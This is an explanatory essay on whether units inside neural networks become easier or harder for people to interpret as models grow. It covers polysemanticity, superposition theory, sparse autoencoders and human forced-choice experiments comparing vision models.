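# Do the units inside neural networks become easier or harder for people to understand as models grow?

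## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple sums. Training sets the numbers that govern those sums (the network's parameters), and nobody decides in advance what any step should represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out afterwards what the steps represent. One of its oldest methods is to take a single small part of a network, collect the inputs that activate it most, and describe what those inputs have in common. Networks have grown enormously since researchers first tried this. The question is whether the parts of larger, better-trained or more capable networks are easier for people to understand, harder, or about the same.

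The answer matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by examining its internals, since the biggest models most need checking. It also matters to scientists who hope to learn from a model that outperforms them at a task such as predicting protein structure, because they can do so only if they can learn the model's internal concepts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count both checking models and learning from them among the field's aims. There is early evidence for the first, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that looking at individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models.

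### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. It passes each image through a stack of layers made of neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation on that image. Neurons in the early layers respond to edges and curves, and those in later layers respond to things like floppy ears and wheels.

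Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying such neurons and thought most of them understandable (*Zoom In*, 2020). One famous exception, in a late layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether these share some visual detail, the researchers had a computer construct images from scratch to excite the neuron as much as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which the researchers took as evidence against a shared detail. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

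A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that people see as unrelated. Such units make it hard to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on human judgement about which things are related. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that responses that look unrelated at first may turn out to have something in common once one knows what the network uses them for.

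Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. This would explain why polysemantic neurons exist. A layer with *n* neurons has room for at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with *n* if they only need to be nearly at right angles. Nearly right angles are enough if the concepts that overlap seldom occur together. A neuron might be polysemantic for some other reason, so finding one does not prove superposition.

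### Neurons in language models

Current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. The MLP block expands the token's list into a longer hidden layer, then condenses the result into an update and adds it to the list. A neuron in a language model is one element of that hidden layer.

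Something in the text activates a neuron, and its activation then changes the token's list. Shone and Dunlap describe this change as the activation multiplied by a fixed vector specific to that neuron. Later layers, and finally the model's choice of the next word, depend on the sum of all these changes.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If concepts are patterns across neurons, reading neurons one by one is the wrong way to understand them. Anthropic (2023) made a similar argument, that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and looked for better units in a small language model.

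*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If each neuron also represents a different concept when it fires alone, the three neurons can represent six concepts.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
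| bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| rain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| law | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| salt | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every neuron here is polysemantic. Neuron 1 fires for cats, chairs and rain, so a person looking only at that neuron could not interpret it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that tries to recover the rows of this table without ever seeing it. It receives only the three activations, over and over, for a great many texts. Its first half, the encoder, turns the three activations into six strengths, *s*₁ to *s*₆. Its second half, the decoder, holds a dictionary of six directions, *d*₁ to *d*₆, each a list of three numbers like a row of the table, and rebuilds the original activity *h* as a weighted sum:

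*h* ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*₆*d*₆

The SAE is trained to rebuild the original activations while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The second requirement matters because different sets of concepts can produce the same activations. For example, "cat" at strength 1 rebuilds the activations (1, 1, 0) exactly, but so do "rain" and "law" at strength 1 each. Training favors "cat" because it needs one nonzero strength instead of two, and this is the right reading as long as texts about both rain and law are rare. The method fails when too many concepts appear at once. A text with a cat, a chair and bread gives (2, 2, 2), but so does a text with rain, law and salt at double strength, so the activations alone don't show which concepts are present.

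The directions an SAE finds are called dictionary features, and they come without names. The SAE's output shows that entry 4 was active at strength 1, but someone still has to read the texts that activate entry 4 and decide what they are about. The same is true of neurons, and the word "unit" covers both. It means any single number computed inside a network that one might try to interpret. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use an equally broad definition in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which lets them apply the same tests to neurons and dictionary features.

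A neuron is part of the model, whereas a dictionary feature depends partly on how the SAE was trained. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly did not.

### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" can mean a model's number of parameters, its width (how many neurons each layer has), its number of layers, the amount of training data, the length of training, or training compute (the total calculation used in training). Most of these rise together in the models that companies release. If the large model in a family has clearer units than the small one, we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the extra width, layers or data made the difference.

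Capability, meaning how well a model performs its tasks, is also distinct from size. Of two models with the same number of parameters, one may perform far better because its developers used cleaner data or a better architecture. If its units are also easier to understand, size does not explain the difference.

People also confuse scale with depth, meaning how far through the network a unit's layer is. Layer 20 is near the end of a model with 24 layers but a quarter of the way through a model with 80. If late units are harder to understand than early ones, a study that compares late layers of a big model with early layers of a small one will mistake an effect of position for an effect of size.

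The researcher also chooses the size of the SAE's dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues describe how, as the dictionary grows, a feature for cats may split into features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons. In the limit, the dictionary would have one entry for every piece of data and would explain nothing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports a similar splitting among neurons when an image model itself has more capacity, with one general car neuron replaced by neurons for many specific cars. Researchers who use a bigger dictionary for a bigger model could easily mistake one kind of splitting for the other.

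### Predicting, naming and explaining the effect

"Interpretable" also has more than one meaning. One is that a person can predict the unit's activity. Researchers can test this by showing people what excites a unit and asking which of two new images will excite it too (a forced-choice test), or by computing how well a written description predicts the unit's activity on new inputs (an explanation score). A person can do well on a forced-choice test without being able to name what they have spotted.

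In another sense, understanding a unit means being able to name what it detects. The cat-and-car neuron shows how this differs from predicting what will excite a unit. Somebody who has seen a dozen of the images that excite it most could probably guess that a new cat face or car front will excite it too, but could only list the things it detects, not give them a single name. Naming also depends on who is doing it. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth blur on the other. Once they saw that this helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background, they thought the same neurons simple and called them high-low frequency detectors.

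A plausible name for a neuron can be a poor guide to when it fires. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that excites the neuron shows an animal, but the name "animal" also covers the bear, monkey and flamingo, which don't excite it. The name "dog" is correct for both dogs but leaves out the cat. "Animal" would score perfectly on a check limited to the pictures that excite the neuron, and many published evaluations have had this limit. Names can also change with the data. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues recount, people gave very different meanings to the same direction inside the language model BERT, depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

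In the most demanding sense, understanding a unit requires a description of how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases and easy to describe. An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind that much earlier work relied on, does not mention John. Even if that description predicted every activation perfectly, a reader would not learn from it what the neuron does to the output.

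### Share, number and coverage

Suppose a person can understand 600 of the 1,000 neurons in a small network and 30,000 of the 100,000 in a large one. The share of understandable neurons halves, from 60% to 30%, but their number rises fiftyfold. The larger network is better for someone looking for new concepts, but it is harder to check for anything unexpected because it has 70,000 unexplained neurons instead of 400.

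In real models, too, the share and the number of neurons a model needs can move in opposite directions as it grows. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) switched off the weakest neurons on each token and measured how many had to stay on to keep the rise in prediction error under a fixed limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 21.5% in the largest (27 billion). The number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. These counts give an idea of how many neurons a person would have to interpret, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could understand them.

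Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job also depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing, for example whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one.

Coverage is the portion of the model's behaviour that the clear units account for, and it can be low even when nearly every unit is clear. Researchers at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activity. Sharkey and colleagues report that this made GPT-4's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The SAE therefore missed much of what made GPT-4 better than the weaker model, however readable its entries were.

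Some of the current disagreement may come from this difference. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Media Monitor* lists among the sceptics, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both could be right if most neurons have a sensible description but those descriptions explain very little of what the neurons compute together.

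## Theoretical reasons to expect clearer or stranger units

Researchers had theories about how growth would affect interpretability well before anyone measured the effect. The best known is a curve that Chris Olah used to draw when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long conversations with Olah, who replied that the account was pretty accurate.

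### Olah's curve

Olah's curve plots how well people can understand a model against how strong the model is. It starts high because a very simple model, such as a linear regression, has a few coefficients that anyone can read. Olah attributes the dip that follows to models of middling strength lacking the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp, and the curve rises until the model performs about as well as a human. Olah expected the curve to fall again beyond that point, as concepts stay crisp but become alien.

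Olah based the rise in the middle on having found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker image network from 2012. This is evidence about capability or architecture more than size, since InceptionV1 has about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet.

The peak near human level and the fall after it were conjecture. When a reader asked in the comments on Hubinger's post where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation". He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. But he thought ordinary image models also have abstractions that people lack until they have studied the models for a long time, and studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped people could learn AlphaGo Zero's abstractions too, and expected the downward slope to mean that each new one takes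 more effort to learn. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls because it assumes an unaided human, and that with AI help it might level off or keep rising.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought the evidence was weak. Image models appeared to use nearly human concepts, but nobody knew in detail how the networks computed them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People share many simple concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot recover them in detail from a brain's wiring.

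### Superposition and width

Superposition is the main theory of how a clear concept could be hard to find in a network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks so small that they could choose all the concepts themselves. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

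*h* = *Wx*,  *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one concept, *b* shifts the outputs up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, giving more weight to more important concepts.

With five concepts and *m* = 2, what the network stores depends on how sparse the concepts are. When every concept is always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

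The geometry of the pentagon explains why. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a concept at full strength causes a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbour, which a slightly negative *b* can remove. The two concepts on the far side get negative readings, which ReLU turns into zeros. A concept that occurs alone therefore interferes little with the others, and the serious errors come when two or more occur together. With five concepts, this happens on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity but on only 8% at 90%.

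Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with *m* = 30 on 400 equally important concepts. The number of concepts stored per dimension depended on the sparsity and hardly at all on the width, so doubling the width doubled the number of concepts stored, as long as many more remained to be learned.

A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, points the same way. If each concept is present with probability *p* = 1 − *S*, the number a network can recover is at most proportional to

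*m* / (*p* log(1/*p*))

A network cannot use all the nearly perpendicular directions it has room for, because the more concepts it stores, the more of them occur at once. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula allows about 4 concepts per dimension when each is present a tenth of the time, and about 145 when each is present a thousandth of the time.

Extra width makes neurons clearer only if the number of concepts learned grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons stores 10,000 concepts, or ten per neuron, and a new model has a layer of 100,000 neurons. If the new layer stores 100,000 concepts, the ratio falls to one per neuron. If it stores a million, the ratio is still ten, and if it stores ten million, the ratio rises to a hundred.

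The theory does not settle which of these happens. Language has a long tail of rare concepts, and Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about people who probably appear less than once in a million tokens. If larger models mostly add rare concepts, they are adding the ones that can share neurons with the least interference. But larger models may also run out of concepts worth learning. Elhage and colleagues list it as an open question whether superposition disappears with scale, stays constant or increases.

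### From dimensions to neurons

In the network above, rotating all the stored directions together would not change the output, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of the *m* numbers. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network with a ReLU on its hidden layer, which does give a reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. The network had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. When each input was present 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single concept. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the most important concepts tended to have dedicated neurons, while less important ones shared neurons.

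*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, which can occur even in a layer with room for every concept. If a layer of two neurons stores one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), there is no superposition, but both neurons still respond to both concepts.

The theory's predictions about depth depend on how rare the features in each layer are. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises towards the end, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later features, such as floppy ears, are rarer than early ones, such as edges. Cammarata instead attributes the rise to the network's architecture, and thinks that most of the apparently arbitrary mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. In language models, though, the first MLP layer is extremely polysemantic in Elhage and colleagues' experience.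 They suggest that it separates the senses of tokens such as "die", which is a different word in English, German and Dutch, and that each of these senses is rare.

Architecture could matter as much as size. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer concepts have to share each neuron.

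All these calculations treat a concept as a direction, but recent evidence weighs against relying on that assumption. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If the meaning of a direction can change with its strength, counting directions will not give the number of concepts.

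### Crowding in the residual stream

A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) gives an example of how an MLP block uses it. One neuron activates when the stream contains both "Michael" and "Jordan", and the block then adds "plays basketball" to the stream for later layers to use.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream is compressed through superposition but the MLP neurons are not. One reason is that if concepts overlapped everywhere, they would interfere too much, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, all write to a stream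 of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also cites a method from the company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into working parts. It yielded fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, while we would expect more if many concepts were packed into the neurons.

The argument concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity. Linsefors adds that a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. If both claims are right, superposition does not make MLP neurons polysemantic in small models or in large ones, so removing it cannot make neurons clearer as models grow. Any trend in their clarity would need another cause, such as architecture, training or the concepts themselves. The residual stream would still hold features in superposition until the model had spare capacity.

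Other researchers still think that MLP neurons are in superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several concepts, depending on the context. But Shone and Dunlap's experiments favour Linsefors's view. If unrelated concepts shared a neuron's one output vector, one would expect the neuron to add some of each whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

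Both sides agree that the stream is crowded. Turner and colleagues explain that, as a result, two unrelated units can appear strongly connected because one writes to the stream and the other reads from it along overlapping directions. Someone who understood every unit could therefore still misread how the model works.

### The case for convergence

Another argument concerns which concepts a model learns, wherever it stores them. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth claims that for most physical systems, a short summary captures whatever matters at a distance. For example, predicting how a gas will push a piston requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. He also claims that human concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable model would have concepts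 much like ours without anybody training it to.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a useful abstraction need not be the only useful one. Competing schools in science often describe the same phenomenon in different terms, and a model might likewise learn good concepts that people do not use.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure how similar two networks are, they take an item, such as a photograph, and find the items that each network places nearest to it. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the networks have in common, averaged over many items.

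Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. The researchers also compared vision models with language models by using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. They give three reasons for this:

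- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few.
- A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best solution.
- Training favours simple solutions, and may do so more strongly in larger networks.

The best match between language and vision models scored only 0.16, meaning that they shared about one neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also accept that an image cannot convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", so models of images and of text may never fully agree. They do not expect convergence from systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure.

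Later work has weakened the evidence. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and agreement appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues (2026) also challenge the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their objection is that part of the measured agreement may be spurious, because more chance correlations are now possible.

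Even if the convergence is real, it doesn't follow that neurons become clearer. Rotating all of a layer's activations mixes up what each neuron responds to, but it preserves the distances between items and therefore the agreement score. Two models could agree perfectly by this measure even if one has readable neurons and the other has none. Work by Dravid and colleagues, which Huh and colleagues cite, provides better evidence about individual neurons. It found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. However, a unit that recurs in many models could still be strange to people.

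### The case for stranger units

Olah's example of dog breeds shows one way units could become harder to understand without becoming less coherent. To tell similar breeds apart, a model needs units for differences that most people never notice. A breeder might name such a unit at once, while an ordinary participant in an experiment could not tell which of two dogs activates it. As models learn more specialised material, more of their units may be clear only to specialists.

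Models may use some patterns that no human expert recognises. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define a feature as something people can understand, because a model such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, might discover a chemical structure that nobody initially recognises. Image classifiers also seem to use such patterns, since changes too small for people to notice can alter their answers. Superposition might explain part of this sensitivity, because vulnerability to such changes more than tripled in the toy models as superposition formed. Extra width would help with sensitivity caused by superposition, but not with sensitivity caused by predictive patterns that people cannot see.

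Ordinary training does not reward a network for using human categories. Networks pick them up from the data, because people choose the labels for images and write the text that language models learn to predict. Learning human concepts should help a language model predict that text, but AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human data. Filan noted in his review that people had learned much about Go from the moves of superhuman programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge gained by examining their internals. He could not tell whether this was because people had not tried.

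### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about width, depth and capability. Some entries below are inferences from the arguments, since their proponents did not address every case.

| Theory | Wider layers | Later layers | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's curve | Clearer units, if lack of capacity was causing confused concepts | No prediction | Clearer units up to about human level, then stranger ones |
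| Superposition in neurons | Clearer neurons only if concepts grow more slowly than neurons | Less clear neurons where concepts are rarer | Less clear neurons at a fixed width, if the model stores more concepts |
| Superposition only in the residual stream | No change in MLP neurons from this cause | No change in MLP neurons from this cause | No change in MLP neurons from this cause |
| Convergence | More agreement between models | No clear prediction | More familiar concepts, though not necessarily one per neuron |
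| Stranger concepts | More units for fine distinctions | No clear prediction | Stranger units, especially without human data |

Comparing neurons with the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help separate these explanations. If large models have unclear neurons because concepts share them, a good SAE should recover features that people find easy to understand. If the concepts themselves are strange, the SAE's features will be strange too. Varying width while holding the data and architecture fixed would test the superposition account more directly, and training models of one size to different levels of skill would separate the effect of capability from that of size.

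## Human tests of vision neurons

Olah and colleagues judged the neurons of InceptionV1 by studying them at length themselves. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether other people, after seeing what excites a unit in the same network, could predict how it would respond to a new photograph. Researchers later used their method, the forced-choice test, to compare small models with large ones.

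### How the test works

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each detector therefore produces a map of activations, with high values wherever its pattern appears. Borowski and colleagues treated each map as one unit and averaged its values to measure how strongly the unit responded to an image. They then ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, by this average.

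A trial goes like this:

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that activate the unit as much as possible. On the other side are nine that activate it as little as possible. These are the maximal and minimal reference images.
2. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the query image that they expect to activate the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
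4. The screen then shows the right answer, so people can learn as they go.

Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues tested how much feature visualizations help. These are synthetic images built to excite a unit, like the ones Olah and colleagues made for the cat-and-car neuron. Ten people worked through 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and performed close to chance with no reference images. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images.

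A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied how many images participants saw. With a single maximal image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine maximal and nine minimal images, it was 91% and 72%. People who had worked with neural networks did no better than people who had not. The experiment didn't test whether some units are clear only to specialists in other subjects, such as dog breeds or birds.

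The researchers made the test as easy as they could because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images help. A correct answer did not always mean that the participant understood the unit. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and could not say how they had done it. Some participants described a shortcut. If one query image obviously belonged with the minimal references, they chose the other.

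A related early experiment showed that comparing people's accuracy with a 50% baseline can overstate how much visualizations help. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had people predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% of the time without them, so the visualizations added 8 points rather than the 18 suggested by a comparison with random guessing.

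### Nine models compared

The work above concerned how best to explain one network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same test to ask whether larger models have clearer units. They had two reasons to expect this. Models trained on more data make more humanlike decisions, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use. A larger model also has more units, so it has less need to store several concepts in each.

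They chose nine models that differ in size, design, training data and training method. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between a layer's position in the network and people's accuracy on its units. A positive number means people did better on later layers.

| Model | What it brings to the comparison | Correlation with layer position |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) | The oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters | 0.28 |
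| DenseNet-201 | Many more layers | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | The standard version of a design that three other models share | 0.16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Training to withstand small, deliberate changes to images | 0.09 |
| Clip ResNet-50 | Training on 400 million captioned images instead of about 1 million from ImageNet | 0.39 (significant) |
| WideResNet-50 | Wider layers | −0.16 |
| ViT-B/32 | A transformer that works on patches of an image | 0.26 |
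| Clip ViT-B/32 | The same kind of transformer, trained on the 400 million captioned images | 0.64 (significant) |
| ConvNeXt-B | A recent convolutional network and the largest model, with 89 million parameters | −0.09 |

They drew 84 units from each model, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Convolutional networks have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have given those layers most of the weight. The averages therefore describe a typical layer more than a typical unit.

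The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five that had obvious answers, to catch inattentive participants. Recruitment continued until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each model and each type of reference image, which gave 30 people per unit. In total, more than 1,900 people completed 133,310 trials on 767 units, and 76,000 of those trials passed every check.

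With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine models. None of the eight newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and the ViT and ConvNeXt models did worse. Most of the differences between models were too small to be statistically significant. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them. (They left out the two transformers, for which there was no accepted way to make such images.)

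Capability made no clear difference either. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures ranged from about 60% to about 85%. The more accurate models did not have clearer units when people saw photographs, and people did somewhat worse on them with synthetic images. People also did no better on models whose decisions were more like human ones.

Units within a model differed much more in how easy they were to understand than models differed on average. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two possible reasons. A unit might be easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or if it responds to only a few images. Neither property predicted how well people did.

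Later work had to confirm or explain this result. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used the human answers to calibrate and check an automated score, which let them compare hundreds of models. They called the earlier comparison "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

### Layer position

In most of the models, a layer's position was a poor predictor of how well people did on its units. The exceptions were the two Clip models, in which later layers were clearly easier. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

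The cause could also be the training task rather than the amount of data. The Clip models learned to match images with captions, while the ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT learned to assign images to ImageNet categories. Captions mention many things besides the main object, so learning from them may be enough to produce nameable concepts in a model's later layers. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model on different amounts of the same caption data.

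GoogLeNet's share of polysemantic neurons rises towards its final layers. If these neurons were harder for people to understand, accuracy should have fallen in later layers, but the correlation between depth and accuracy was slightly positive and not significant. Polysemantic neurons may not lower scores on this test much because, as with the cat-and-car neuron, a participant can match a new image to similar ones without knowing what connects them to the rest.

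### Less extreme images

The query images in the main experiment activated their units very strongly. For each unit, the researchers reserved the 180 most activating images as references and took the query images from the next 20. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so all 200 were in the top 0.02%.

They repeated the test on ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 with the same kind of references but less extreme query images. These came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the others, but about 12,800 images activate it even more. Accuracy dropped sharply in the medium version and kept falling as the query images became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance in a harder version.

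This test would be unfair if the strongest images formed a separate group, because the references would then show one kind of behaviour and the query images another. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty, but they found the same decline in those 63 alone.

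The units that people found easiest in the original test did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions. A score of 80% therefore means that people can recognise a unit's most extreme examples, but it is a poor guide to whether they can predict how the unit responds to ordinary images. The harder versions covered only two models, which share a design, so the experiment does not show whether scores would fall less for larger models.

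### Does "no effect found" mean no effect?

On their project page, the researchers state that none of the design choices significantly affected how interpretable units are, and that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than the eight other models. Both claims are too strong for the data. The differences are mostly not significant, so they do not establish that GoogLeNet is best, and failing to find an effect of scale does not show that there is none.

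The experiment was designed to detect large differences. In a pilot, the researchers and their lab colleagues had average scores on GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50 that differed by about 10 percentage points. The team decided that a gap of that size would matter in practice and chose the number of units needed to detect it reliably. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot, the margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly plus or minus 4.5 points, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a true gain of three or four points.

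The largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so small gains across that range could add up in much larger models. By 2023 there was a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its developers had not released it. If each thirteenfold increase added three points, a model of that size would be more than six points ahead of ConvNeXt-B. Given the trends they saw, Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that testing more models would change the picture drastically. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

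The bigger difficulty is that the models differ in more than size. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B, for example, are also years apart in design. If larger size made units clearer and newer design made them less clear, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also drew units from different kinds of layers. In GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each block, and in the transformers only the MLP layers. In the other networks they also used normalization layers, which rescale activations, and the points where a block's output joins the main stream.

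A few pairs of models come closer to a controlled comparison. WideResNet-50 is a wider version of ResNet-50, so comparing them bears most directly on superposition. People did not find the wider model's units noticeably easier to understand. Perhaps the wider network had learned correspondingly more concepts, the gain was too small to detect, or superposition was not what made these units hard to understand. Clip models were trained on about 400 times as much data as the ordinary models, but they also learned a different task.

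### A control experiment

All these comparisons assume that a given score means the same thing in every model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the minimal references but replaced the maximal ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what excites the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%.

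They scored more than that on both models:

- On ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%).
- On ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination, a shortcut that participants had described to Borowski and colleagues years before. In one of their examples, the minimal references make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so a participant can solve the trial by rejecting one query image without being able to say what the unit does detect. The earlier finding that people scored near chance without references supports this explanation, because they should have done better if the answer could be guessed from the two query images alone.

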